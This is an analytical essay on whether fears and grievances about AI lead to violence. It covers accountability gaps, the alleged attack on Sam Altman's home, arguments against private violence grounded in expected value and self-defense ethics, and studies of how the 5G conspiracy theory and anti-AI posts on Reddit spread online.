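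Veilleux-Lepage argues that a reader can go from published warnings about AI to violence without distorting the warnings, whereas most violent ideologies distort the sources they borrow from. Those who issue the warnings already describe the danger and name the companies, and they often say that governments are failing. To justify violence, a reader only has to add that no lawful remedy is left and that the duty to act is theirs. The people who issue the warnings overwhelmingly reject both additions.

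The online posts of the man accused of attacking Altman's home seem to follow this path. According to The Soufan Center, they moved from an interest in AI safety to fear of extinction, and finally to approval of martyrdom. He had joined the online forum of a group that wants to pause AI development. The group distanced itself from the attack, as did many others that worry about AI. These facts don't settle whether private violence would be justified if the danger were as great as he allegedly believed.

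### The accountability gap

Veilleux-Lepage, who teaches at the Royal Military College of Canada, proposed a framework to explain why AI might produce grievances like these. The framework, published in April 2026 in West Point's journal CTC Sentinel, has three domains. The first, the economic order, covers lost work, concentrated wealth and the local costs of data centers. The second, state and institutional power, covers surveillance, AI weapons and the failure to regulate, including the failure to prevent a catastrophe. The third, the social and personal fabric, covers loneliness, loss of identity and direct injury by AI systems.

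Two mechanisms operate in all three domains. One is the accountability gap, in which AI contributes to a harm but no particular person seems to have decided on it. The other is what he calls the tempo problem, in which AI spreads faster than regulators, labor laws and professional licensing can adapt. These usually limit the disruption from new technology, but they take years or decades to change, so complaints build up before anyone has the power or duty to deal with them.

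Suppose a woman with a back injury applies for a disability benefit. The agency's software gives her a low score, and she gets a refusal letter. Her caseworker can see the score but can't explain or change it. The agency says a contractor built the software, and the contractor says the agency approved the rules. Months earlier, engineers who had never heard of her chose what the software would measure. The agency and the contractor may both be telling the truth, but she still has no income and nobody to argue with.

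Her position is worse because the law moves more slowly than the technology. The agency installed the software in a few months, but no law yet requires it to explain a score, and a court case could take years. Her complaint also grows. It began as a dispute with the state, but soon it is also about rent and the humiliation of having a machine treat her as a liar.

She can then find in a narrative the culprit that the agency didn't name. In the plot version, elites want to get rid of people like her. In the dispossession version, the contractor's founder gets rich from refusals. If the founder is out of reach, she may turn her anger on the caseworker, who had almost no control over the result. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Veilleux-Lepage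 expects target substitution to work in a similar way.

The letter might have interrupted this sequence if it had named an official who could reverse the decision and offered a hearing within a month. Even if the official had still said no, the woman would have known who made the decision and why. Veilleux-Lepage makes a similar argument for New York's moratorium. The National quotes him as saying that a pause narrows the accountability gap if the state uses it to study the effects on water and the environment and publish its findings.

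He acknowledges that the framework is theoretical and that he hasn't tested it on a representative set of cases. He also says that it may work differently in China or the Gulf states, since his examples come mostly from North America and Western Europe, and that it doesn't predict how often violence will happen. He notes that hundreds of millions of people live with the conditions he describes and only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone. He considers the conditions necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient.

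Even "necessary" is a strong claim, and it would be hard to disprove because the framework depends on whether people feel that the channels are closed. After an attack, one can nearly always say that the attacker felt this. A better test would compare people who received the same kind of refusal, some with a right to a prompt hearing and some without. Threats against agency staff are common enough that such a study might find a difference, but attacks are probably too rare.

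### Is AI only a new label?

A skeptic could say that AI explains very little here. People hated rich executives, distrusted the government and fought over local construction long before ChatGPT. HSToday stresses that anti-technology extremism is neither new nor a single ideology. City Journal argues that data centers are an easy target for many kinds of progressive grievances. It quotes the activist Astra Taylor, who called opposition to data centers one of the biggest political opportunities she had ever seen.

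Some cases support the skeptic. Protesters in Memphis objected to Musk's politics as well as to pollution from the data center of his company xAI. According to *In the Worldview of the San Diego Mosque Shooters* (Abrams, 2026), the attackers saw technology as a threat, but the target they chose was a mosque. The accountability gap isn't unique to AI either. Large bureaucracies refused claims without anyone seeming responsible long before they had software to do it, and the anger over Thompson's company was about insurance.

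Veilleux-Lepage's framework is compatible with part of this objection. He distinguishes between AI creating a grievance, making it worse, and giving scattered complaints a single target. The skeptic accepts only the last. The five narratives differ in how well they unite complaints against one target.

| Narrative | Older grievance | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Secret plot | Myths of hidden control, often by Jews | A new supposed instrument of control |
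| Lever for collapse | Hatred of industrial civilization | New targets |
| Dispossession | Anger at inequality and executives | A new threat to skilled and office work |
| Injury to a family or town | Disputes over pollution, noise and bills | Harm linked to chatbots, and much higher demand for electricity |
| Extinction | Fear of nuclear war | A danger that would come from the technology's own actions |

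The skeptic is largely right about the first two narratives. A person who believes that Jews secretly run the world would still believe it if every AI company closed tomorrow, and a militant accelerationist would find something else to attack. The extinction narrative is the hardest to explain away. Fear of nuclear war is similar in scale, but someone who fears that AI will kill everyone is afraid of AI itself, not nuclear weapons.

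Narratives of dispossession and injury are mixed, which affects what governments can expect from a remedy. A fair tariff and a proper hearing could settle a dispute that is really about a town's electricity. They would do much less for a resident who already hated the council and saw the data center as a better reason to hate it.

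## Does a risk of extinction justify private violence?

Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone can argue for violence without any conspiracy theory. Most people accept that a person may use force, even deadly force, to stop an attacker from killing someone innocent. If AI companies are going to kill everyone, the argument goes, using force to stop the people who run them looks like defense of others on a very large scale.

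People who think the danger is imaginary also make this argument, usually to embarrass those who take the danger seriously. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026) collected posts claiming that anyone who really expected extinction would support killing AI leaders. Some posters accused campaigners who condemned the attack of being cowards or frauds. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and shares the fear of extinction, calls this a trap, because critics can denounce campaigners as dangerous if they support violence and ignore them if they don't.

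Everyone who argues this way, sincerely or not, takes for granted that violence would reduce the danger.

### What would an attack change?

The expected benefit of an attack is the amount by which it would lower the probability of extinction, multiplied by what extinction would destroy:

expected benefit = (risk without the attack − risk with the attack) × what is at stake

Extinction would kill the roughly eight billion people alive today and rule out all future generations. Lowering the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, which is why the argument for violence can seem to justify almost anything. But an attack might also make extinction more likely. The numbers below are invented to show how this affects the calculation.

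| Effect of the attack | Probability | Change in extinction risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows dangerous work | 10% | Falls by 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 |
| Discredits advocates and costs them a treaty | 20% | Rises by 1 in 100,000 | −16,000 |
| Changes nothing | 70% | None | 0 |
| Total | 100% | Rises by 1 in a million | −8,000 |

Counting future generations doesn't help. If the stakes are a million times larger, so is the expected loss.

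Now suppose the attacker thinks an attack is equally likely to raise the risk by one in a million or lower it by the same amount. The expected benefit is then zero, whatever the stakes. If the attacker thinks the attack is slightly more likely to help, by 51% to 49%, the formula gives 160 lives saved, or 200 million if ten quadrillion future people are at stake. That benefit comes entirely from a two-point gap between two guesses, and someone who leaned the other way would calculate an equally large loss. Large stakes make it more important to know whether an attack would raise or lower the risk, but they aren't evidence for either answer.

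Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, thinks an attack would achieve nothing useful. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he argues that everyone in the industry is replaceable. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would hire someone else. If a government ruined one company, its competitors would buy the chips. No single researcher holds the secret to superhuman AI, so another would find the missing piece a few months later. He also thinks that stopping 5% of AI research would only mean everyone dies slightly later, whereas closing one coal plant does leave the world slightly cooler.

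This argument is weakest on the question of delay. A few months could matter if governments were close to agreeing on a treaty, and some commenters on the essay guessed that the attacker hoped to gain time or frighten others out of the industry. But an attack also endangers such a treaty. Companies can respond with guards and greater secrecy, and the staff who stay may be the ones who worry least about safety. Mowshowitz reports that after the April attack a senior White House official treated talk of extinction as incitement, and that someone else called for an end to "non-expert activism". Nobody has shown that the attack changed a lawmaker's vote, but it gave opponents of regulation a new argument.

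### Does violence help movements win?

Yudkowsky also says that statistics favor nonviolent movements. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared major resistance campaigns against states between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth think nonviolent campaigns attract more participants and sympathy. Governments also find it harder to justify repressing them, and police and officials are more likely to change sides.

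The figures are less solid than their fame suggests. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the eight statistical models from the pair's later book and found that the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant in three of them, including the one with the most controls. Failed peaceful campaigns are also easy to overlook because they leave fewer traces than failed armed ones. In Dworschak's simulations, adding one such failure was enough, on average, to overturn the main result. This leaves the comparison with violence unsettled, though Dworschak points out that it doesn't mean civil resistance fails. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, report that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001.

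The comparison also has little to do with a lone attacker. Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims about the empirical success* (2025) quotes an objection from Benjamin Case, who has written a book on riots and street protest. He points out that the "violent" campaigns in the original data are essentially wars, and that the data include no measure of riots or other unarmed violence. Someone who firebombs a house because they want an AI law is neither fighting a civil war nor trying to overthrow a government.

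Research on terrorism is more relevant. Stephan and Chenoweth cite the political scientist Max Abrahms, who found that terrorist groups achieved their policy goals only 7% of the time. Even those groups had an advantage over a lone attacker, because a group can offer to stop if the government gives in, while a lone attacker can't make that promise for the next one.

#### Radical flanks

An attack might still help if it made peaceful campaigners look reasonable by comparison, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports such an effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Participants read about one activist group, whose tactics varied, and then about a moderate group, described the same way to everyone. In the climate experiment, the first group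 either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group was 73 out of 100 among people who had read about the radical tactics and 69 among the rest. The radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them and did not measurably change support for climate policy.

That gain is small, and the experiments can't separate the effects of disruption from those of violence. The climate experiment combined property damage with throwing things at people's cars, and in the animal rights experiment the radical group blocked traffic and some of its members advocated violence. The setting also favored moderates, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and nobody told them that the groups were really the same. In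 April 2026 some commentators did treat moderates and radicals as the same, calling the man accused of attacking Altman's home a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI replied in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had posted 34 messages on its public forum but had never had a role in the group.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a larger experiment, tested how 8,001 French citizens reacted to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax. The experiment found no benefit for moderates. For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two smaller experiments on movements with a violent flank. The flank increased support for the moderates in one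 experiment, but only reduced support for the radicals in the other.

A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarized in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that radical flanks can help or harm moderates, and that harm is more likely when the radicals use violence. Evidence that blocking roads sometimes helps moderates therefore does little to justify arson.

The record of armed groups is no better. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, studied 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns and found no overall benefit from simultaneous armed struggles. Fewer people joined the nonviolent campaigns when there was also an armed struggle, which may have reduced the campaigns' chances of success. None of these studies examined an attempt to kill an executive, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork, but they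 give an attacker little reason to expect a benefit.

### The ethics of defensive force

Even an effective attack could violate the victim's rights. Philosophers who write about self-defense and defense of others commonly discuss four conditions for using force: necessity, imminence, proportionality and liability.

Force is necessary only if it would help to avert the threat and no less harmful method would work as well. An attack that doesn't reduce the risk of extinction fails this test. One that did would still fail if lawful methods would work as well, though these are slow and AI companies often resist them. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that Altman recommends working within the democratic process, although OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. That is a fair complaint about OpenAI, but New York's moratorium shows that the democratic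 process can still work despite lobbying.

Imminence means that the threat is about to be carried out. Many philosophers value this condition mainly as a sign that force is necessary, since there is usually time to get help against a more distant threat. They may therefore allow a captive to use force tonight if she knows that her kidnapper will kill her next week and tonight is her only chance to escape. Someone who expects extinction may feel like that captive, because it could be too late to act once a sufficiently dangerous AI exists. But the captive knows who will kill her and that nobody is coming to help, whereas a forecast of extinction depends on future AI systems, on how well people can control them, and on decisions that governments and companies haven't yet made.

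Proportionality requires weighing the harm an attack would do against the harm that particular attack would prevent, allowing for the chance that it fails. An attack that would prevent nothing is disproportionate, even if the threat is the death of eight billion people. Harm to bystanders also counts heavily. A fire at an executive's home endangers relatives, neighbors and firefighters who have threatened nobody.

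A person is liable to defensive force if they have lost their usual right not to be attacked. On an influential account by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, people lose that right when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. The argument for violence is strongest against an executive who says that a product could kill everyone and builds it anyway. Even that executive may sincerely believe that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead, and any catastrophe would also depend on investors, customers and rival companies. Contributing to an uncertain danger is very different from aiming a gun at someone. The argument is weaker still against a receptionist, or a councilor who voted for a data center. McMahan also holds that people are liable only to harm that would serve a defensive purpose, so on his account even a reckless executive isn't liable to an attack that would protect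 nobody.

### Why follow a rule against killing?

Someone who has considered all this and still concludes that a killing would be justified should distrust that conclusion. People who decide they personally must kill for the good of humanity are wrong far more often than right, and despair or illness can make bad reasoning feel sound.

This gets worse as more people ask the question. If 10,000 frightened people consider violence and 99.9% of them reject it, ten will still attack. Those ten will probably be the people who most overestimated the benefits. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. A rule against violence protects everyone from the worst judgment in the group if each person follows it even when they think an exception is justified.

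Supporters of faster AI could also use any exception to the rule against private violence. Mowshowitz notes that some of them call anyone who delays AI a murderer, on the theory that AI will cure diseases. They could multiply the large number of lives AI might save by a small probability and conclude that violence against AI's critics is justified. One of those critics, Gary Marcus, has said that an investor called for violence against him.

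A firm rule against private violence could forbid the right act in some imaginable case. Few people condemn the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944, but those officers were trying to stop a dictator who was already murdering millions of people and had abolished elections. Someone who attacks an AI executive in a democracy is relying on a disputed forecast and can still campaign for a law. The rule is worth keeping because people who were mistaken would use an exception much more often than people who were right.

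Mowshowitz holds that violence would be wrong even if it worked. He complains that critics are quick to fault campaigners who call it ineffective without adding that it is immoral, and says campaigners emphasize its ineffectiveness because that is less obvious than its immorality. This defense is reasonable, but the critics are partly right, because someone whose only objection to murder is that it doesn't work might change their mind if they came to believe that it did.

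### The 2023 proposal to enforce a ban

Yudkowsky rejects private violence but wants states to be ready to use force. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an article for Time magazine, he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, in which companies use huge numbers of chips to create their most capable models. Governments would shut down the largest groups of chips, track chip sales and allow no exceptions for their own militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a datacenter for such runs, he wrote, the other governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

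Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than a nuclear war that his policy might cause. This is a serious objection to the policy, but the policy was for governments and did not permit private individuals to attack anyone.

In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky explains why he thinks the difference between lawful force and private violence matters. When the law works well, people know the rules in advance and can avoid force by obeying them. Private attackers give their victims no rule to obey, and nobody can know how many attackers there might be. A treaty could also cover every country, whereas attacking one data center leaves all the others running. He compares AI to nuclear weapons. People who feared nuclear war in 1945 worked for international controls instead of attacking the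 owners of uranium-mining companies, because such attacks would not have stopped countries from building bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually cooperated on many of those controls.

One commenter accepted that predictable enforcement is better than vigilantism, but denied that states always provide it or that only states can. The commenter argued that Parliament was defending established rules that the king had broken in the English Civil War. This is a good objection to treating all state force as lawful and all other force as chaotic, but it doesn't justify violence by a lone attacker, who doesn't act for an institution like Parliament and isn't accountable to anyone.

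Other critics think the distinction makes no difference. One post that Mowshowitz quotes claimed that anyone willing to attack another country to stop AI has no principled reason to reject smaller attacks. But people can support armed police without supporting vigilantes. Still, some readers may lose sight of the distinction, especially if they believe that governments will never act. In 2023 a commenter on the Time article wrote that Yudkowsky's proposals were deranged if the risk was about 1%, but that at 50% or more "we all become Butlerian Jihadists", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. On that reasoning, the size of the risk alone determines whether violence is justified, regardless of who uses it or whether it would work. The comment was probably half a joke, and it is not evidence that the article moved anyone toward violence.

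Yudkowsky complains that opponents invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centers. He had described governments enforcing an agreement, and he now says there would be no reason to use a nuclear weapon on a data center. But he did accept some risk of nuclear war in the original article, so his critics did not invent that concern.

After the April 2026 attack, he wrote that Altman should have to fear only the force of law, like everyone else. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones" and rejected the claim that talking about extinction incites violence.

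Yudkowsky also addressed young people who might see themselves as humanity's defenders. Some supporters of faster AI had been daring them to turn violent, and he told them to ask why. He thinks these supporters expected to benefit from an attack. Some may only have wanted to make his side look inconsistent, but the calls to silence campaigners after the attack suggest he was right about who would benefit.

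## How do these narratives spread online?

The best-measured case of a story about technology spreading online before a wave of attacks is the false claim that 5G, a mobile phone technology, caused Covid-19 or made it worse. People began making the claim in early 2020, while companies were installing 5G around the world. By the end of April, Britain had seen dozens of suspected arson attacks on phone masts.

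### The 5G theory

In *'Corona? 5G? or both?'*, Bruns, Harrington and Hurcombe (2020) traced the theory linking 5G to the coronavirus through 89,664 Facebook posts from January 1 to April 12, 2020. They could search only public pages, public groups and verified profiles. For each post, they added up the followers of all the pages that shared it. These totals are useful for comparing posts but don't show how many people read them, because many followers never saw the post and some people follow several of the pages.

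| Date in 2020 | What people shared | Combined followers of the pages that shared it |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | A French blog post, the first in the data to connect 5G with Wuhan, where the outbreak began | At least 65,000 |
| January 27 | An English-language post on an entertainment site's forum | At least 1.1 million |
| February 26 | A Romanian post that added a deadly vaccine and a plot to depopulate the Earth | More than 3.9 million |
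| From March 16 | News stories about a singer who endorsed the theory | At least 39 million |
| From March 30 | A post that urged people to burn 5G equipment | At least 7.8 million |
| April 4 | A four-word post by the rapper Wiz Khalifa, asking whether the cause was the virus, 5G or both | More than 39.5 million |

The French post spread little beyond people who already opposed 5G or vaccines, or who sympathized with other protest movements. As the theory moved into other languages, people adapted it to what they already believed. Some said that 5G caused the symptoms and that the virus didn't exist. Others said the virus was a pretext for a vaccine that 5G would activate. These versions contradicted each other, but each group could share the one that suited it and blame its usual target, such as Bill Gates, George Soros or the World Health Organization.

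Offline events probably helped these claims spread. At the end of January the British government let the Chinese company Huawei help build its 5G network, against American advice, and daily posts rose from fewer than 30 to between 80 and 220. They rose again as countries imposed lockdowns. One popular video claimed that the lockdown was a cover for putting 5G masts on American schools while parents and teachers were away. Some narratives about AI justify violence in a similar way, by describing an urgent danger that people have no chance to object to. Bruns and colleagues show that the surges coincided with these events, but not that the events caused them.

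Celebrities then brought the theory to far more people. On March 16 the American singer Keri Hilson endorsed it in tweets she soon withdrew. Almost all the news stories about her mocked the theory, but most also repeated the tweets word for word. A video by the British boxer Amir Khan got little attention until a sports news site, whose page had 25.7 million followers, embedded it in an article.

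The post that urged arson had a much smaller potential audience. It circulated mostly in southern Africa, but it also appeared in several Facebook groups named after British cities, including Leeds and Manchester, each with fewer than 500 followers. Bruns and colleagues think this post may have prompted the British fires of the following days. If it did, a few small groups had more influence on the arson than pages with tens of millions of followers.

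Bruns and colleagues cite a count of 61 suspected arson attacks in the United Kingdom by April 30. *Detecting nuance in conspiracy discourse* reports at least 80 burned masts. The timing makes the theory a likely motive for many of the fires, but *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories* points out that most of the arsonists are unknown. The motive is clearer for those who harassed phone engineers in Britain and those who kidnapped technicians in Peru, because they cited the supposed dangers of 5G.

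How many people believed the theory is also unclear. In a British survey from May 2020, more than 20% agreed at least a little that 5G caused the illness, but the survey offered four ways to agree and only one to disagree. In a Norwegian survey with balanced answer options, 2.4% agreed that 5G affected the spread of the virus. The countries and questions also differed, so the answer options may not explain the whole gap. Even if only 2% of British adults believed the theory, that would be about a million people, compared with roughly 80 burned masts.

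#### Belief and approval of violence

In *Pylons ablaze*, Jolley and Paterson (2020) surveyed 601 people in Britain on April 10, 2020, soon after the fires began. They asked how strongly people believed the 5G theory, then showed them a news report about real mast fires. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how justified the fires were and how likely they would be to do something similar.

People who believed the theory more strongly also saw the fires as more justified. The correlation was 0.53 (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one), which is fairly strong for a survey of this kind. Belief was less strongly correlated with willingness to take part (0.31), and the average willingness was 1.2 out of 7, close to the lowest possible answer.

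Belief in the 5G theory had almost no correlation (0.03) with approval of violence in general. This suggests that believers were more willing to excuse violence only when it targeted something they thought was making people ill. People who tended to see conspiracies in general were slightly more accepting of violence of any kind.

Jolley and Paterson proposed that the theory makes people angry and that anger makes violence seem justified, especially to people prone to paranoia. Their data fit this idea, but the role of anger was very small. Each extra point of belief in the theory went with 0.44 extra points of justification for violence, and anger accounted for only 0.01 of that. One reason may be that they measured how angry people felt at that moment, not how angry they were with phone companies.

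The survey also measured everything at once, so it can't show what came first. Someone who enjoyed seeing the masts burn could have adopted the theory afterwards as an excuse. In the two-pyramids model, the results concern radicalization of opinion, since no participant is known to have committed arson.

### Insults on Reddit

For AI, the closest equivalent to the Facebook study looks at Reddit, a site made up of user-run communities called subreddits. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Four are general forums about AI. The other 21, which the study calls polarized, exist to oppose AI, support it or argue about it.

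Zhang and colleagues measured how many of the posts were toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Harsh criticism of AI or of a company didn't count unless it became insulting. Three researchers labeled a sample of 766 posts by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. Zhang and colleagues then tested ten automated methods and chose an OpenAI language model, which agreed best with those labels. In the sample, the researchers had also marked as toxic 73% of the posts that the model flagged, and the model flagged 79% of the posts that the researchers had marked.

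Researchers used a model to label 335,647 posts, after removing deleted, empty and very short ones. In the polarized communities 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones, and the gap remained after they corrected for the model's errors. But people join the polarized communities to argue, so the 30% figure is not an estimate of how often opponents of AI in general write toxic posts.

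Toxic posts were at least as common in pro-AI communities (35.6%) as in anti-AI ones (29.1%), though the difference was not statistically significant when each subreddit counted equally. In pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, while in anti-AI communities 46.5% attacked people who use or defend it. Members of some smaller anti-AI communities mostly insulted AI systems and their output instead. In the general forums, most toxic posts were about AI systems and companies.

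These figures measure toxicity, not support for violence. A post that calls AI artists talentless idiots is toxic but doesn't threaten anyone. The model might well have labeled a polite argument that killing an executive would save lives as non-toxic, because nobody asked it to look for violence. The cleaning may also have removed some of the worst posts, since moderators often delete threats. So the study can't show whether calls for violence are common on Reddit, or which side makes more of them.

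Zhang and colleagues also looked for what they call anti-AI actions, which are nonviolent and include blocking the programs that collect training data, boycotting AI products and checking schoolwork for AI-written text. They found 3,312 posts that proposed or seriously discussed one. Of the people who wrote these posts, 27.4% had also posted something toxic, compared with 11.4% of all authors. This doesn't necessarily mean they are more hostile, because they also post much more than other people and so have more chances to post something toxic.

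When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for how much people posted and which subreddit they mainly used, the result reversed. People who posted about an action had about 31% lower odds of having also posted something toxic than other users did. Among people who did both, the toxic post came first no more often than chance would predict. Certain kinds of action were more common in communities whose members directed more of their abuse at AI's supporters, but the members who posted abuse were often not the ones who posted about taking action.

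This is some evidence against the idea that people on these forums progress from insults to action. The evidence is limited because discussing a tool is very different from using it, and even more different from attacking someone. The search also relied mainly on the names of known tools, so it missed most actions that didn't involve one.

### Tracking threats

The Soufan Center monitors posts about AI for violent language, which the Reddit study did not do. Its analysts read posts themselves and also collect them automatically. In November 2025, the Soufan Center wrote that online threats to sabotage data centers had proliferated over the previous year. In May 2026, it described the number of violent comments as "small but growing".

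Neither report gives the number of posts examined or the share that was violent, so outsiders can't tell whether the discussion became more violent or just larger. If threats rise from 10 in 1,000 posts to 100 in 10,000, there are ten times as many threats but the rate hasn't changed. Toxicity on Reddit followed a similar pattern in the polarized communities, where the number of usable posts rose from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026, while the toxic share has been fairly stable since 2024. A spike in posts around new image-generation software in March 2025 barely changed that share.

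More threats are a problem for the people who receive them and the police who have to read them, even if the rate is constant. But a rising count alone isn't evidence that opponents of AI are becoming more violent.

Lawful opposition spreads online too. The Soufan Center noticed that when people living near data centers posted about noise, electricity bills or polluted water, residents of other places soon tried to stop projects in their own areas. Some of those stories were exaggerated, but it is ordinary politics to read about other people's experiences and then go to a council meeting.

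### Two routes to violence

In a November 2026 article for GNET, the researcher Jordyn Abrams writes that anti-technology content on social media could lead to violence either through single-issue hostility to technology or through extremist movements with other goals. Abrams relies on selected cases, which can show that both routes exist but not how many people take them.

If the allegations are true, the man arrested in Italy on April 3, 2026, on suspicion of preparing attacks inspired by Theodore Kaczynski is an example of the single-issue route. According to Lubrano, he ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers, where he allegedly shared instructions for making weapons and encouraged attacks on major institutions. Particle News, a news aggregator and a weak source, reports in *Italy Detains Teramo Man Accused of Posting Bomb and 3D-Printed Gun Guides* that he is charged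 with terrorist training and glorifying terrorist crimes, not with carrying out a particular attack.

That audience is large, but the follower count has the same weakness as the totals in the 5G study, since it doesn't show who saw the alleged instructions or approved of them. Some followers may just have liked posts about nature.

The attack on the Islamic Center of San Diego is an example of the other route. On May 18, 2026, two teenagers murdered three people there and then killed themselves. They livestreamed the attack and left a long document. Abrams finds anti-technology themes in the document, including eco-fascism, admiration for Kaczynski, dislike of government surveillance and a wish to sabotage industry.

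The document also uses the term "AI slop", but this is a weak sign because Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year in 2025, and many people who like technology use it. The sabotage of industry is a stronger sign because it was one of an attacker's goals.

The FBI said the two attackers had met online and shared a "broad hatred" of different religions and races, according to The New Neo's *The San Diego Islamic Center shooters* (2026). The Tyee (2026) concludes that their worldview wasn't built around a single grievance. Hostility to technology may have made their other beliefs feel more complete, but there is no sign that they would have spared the mosque without it.

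The Soufan Center's monitoring gives the second route some wider support. It often found that posts calling for violence against AI overlapped with accelerationism, eco-extremism or personal grievances. The 5G theory also spread partly through groups that already had other enemies. Someone who monitors only anti-AI forums could therefore miss people who pick up the same narrative in a neo-Nazi chat group.

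### Memes, praise and platforms

Researchers often say that memes, meaning jokes, images and short videos that people copy and alter, help to radicalize young people. *The New Crusade* (Sangwan, 2026) reports that the San Diego attackers thought memes and edited videos had radicalized more people than any book or manifesto, although they also wrote a long manifesto. Their accounts on video, music and gaming platforms were full of the kind of material they recommended.

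Sangwan argues that people can pick up the humor and friendships of an extremist community through gaming or fan groups, long before they adopt its ideology. That may be what happened in San Diego, where one attacker also wrote about years of loneliness and rejection. But millions of teenagers share jokes in such groups, and a few attackers' histories can't show how much the memes contributed. Zhang and colleagues analyzed only the text of Reddit posts, so their study doesn't show this either. Any effect of memes on violence over AI is still an assumption that hasn't been measured.

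There is better evidence that attackers imitate each other. Far-right communities online celebrate past murderers as "saints", and The Tyee describes a chain in which each attacker adds ideas or tactics for the next. The San Diego attackers presented themselves as heirs of the Christchurch gunman and livestreamed their attack as he had. They also hoped to give readers an identity they could share without joining an organization.

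Praise for attackers is also part of the online reaction to AI. After the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, Lubrano found people who sympathized with the attacker, including one who suggested that it should happen every night. Lubrano warns that such sympathy could lead to copycat attacks. The warning has some basis, because two of the men accused of attacks in April 2026 had reportedly invoked the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson. But they could have learned about the killing from the news, and nobody has separated the effect of online praise from the effect of hearing about the crime.

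Another popular explanation is recommendation systems, the software that selects which posts or videos each user sees. An analyst interviewed by Il Foglio (2026) describes someone who starts with videos about the war in Gaza, moves on to conspiracy theories and ends with terrorist propaganda and manuals. The analyst thinks that both neo-Nazis and jihadists are first exposed on open platforms and later radicalized in closed chat groups.

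The sequence is plausible, but it describes an imagined person and isn't about AI. The Facebook and Reddit studies recorded what people posted, not what the software showed them. Even a viewing history wouldn't show whether recommendations created a person's interest, because someone who already searches for violent videos will get recommendations for more of them. A good test would vary the recommendations and compare what people went on to watch and believe.

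Chat servers are even harder to assess. Bruns and colleagues couldn't see private groups or messages, where the Il Foglio analyst expects the most serious radicalization. Open servers are easier to study, but they can also mislead. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted on a campaign group's open Discord server, but so had many people who are not accused of anything. A busy forum can also depend on very few people. In one subreddit that Zhang and colleagues studied, a single software developer wrote more than half of the posts.

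Researchers have measured the reach of only one of these influences in detail, news coverage, and only for 5G. Reporters may spread the writings of someone accused of attacking an AI company by reprinting them, much as the mocking stories about Hilson spread her tweets, but a larger audience doesn't necessarily mean more believers.

News organizations also spread corrections. One BBC article about scientists' responses to the 5G theory went out to about 51 million followers through the BBC News Facebook page alone. The WHO's most visible correction on Facebook was an image shared by pages with 23.3 million followers, but it didn't appear until April 10, days after people had started burning masts.

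## Does fear of AI lead people to violence?

American adults who fear technology are more likely than others to support political violence. A 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* found a "robust association" between the two, according to GNET. "Robust" usually means that a link survives when researchers change the details of their analysis, not that the link is strong. If 4% of fearful people and 3% of everyone else supported violence, a large enough survey could still find a robust association.

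Even a strong association would not show that fear makes people support violence. People who already want to hurt the powerful might seek out frightening stories about them. Something else, such as age, could also cause both. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?*, a reanalysis of research from 1995 to 2025, found that young adults were the most likely to support political violence in many recent surveys, and the Pew Research Center reports that young Americans are increasingly wary of AI.

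Researchers can adjust for age, but a general tendency to feel threatened is harder to measure. *Fear, loathing, and support for political violence in the United States*, by UC Davis researchers, examines the link between support for violence and racism, xenophobia and other kinds of fear and hatred. *Fear of social change and political illiberalism mediate populism's link to support* (Dolan, 2023) describes research suggesting that worry about social change helps explain why some populists are open to violence. Someone who dreads social change may fear AI as one part of it. Researchers who asked only about technology would then attribute that person's support for violence to AI rather than to a much older fear of social change.

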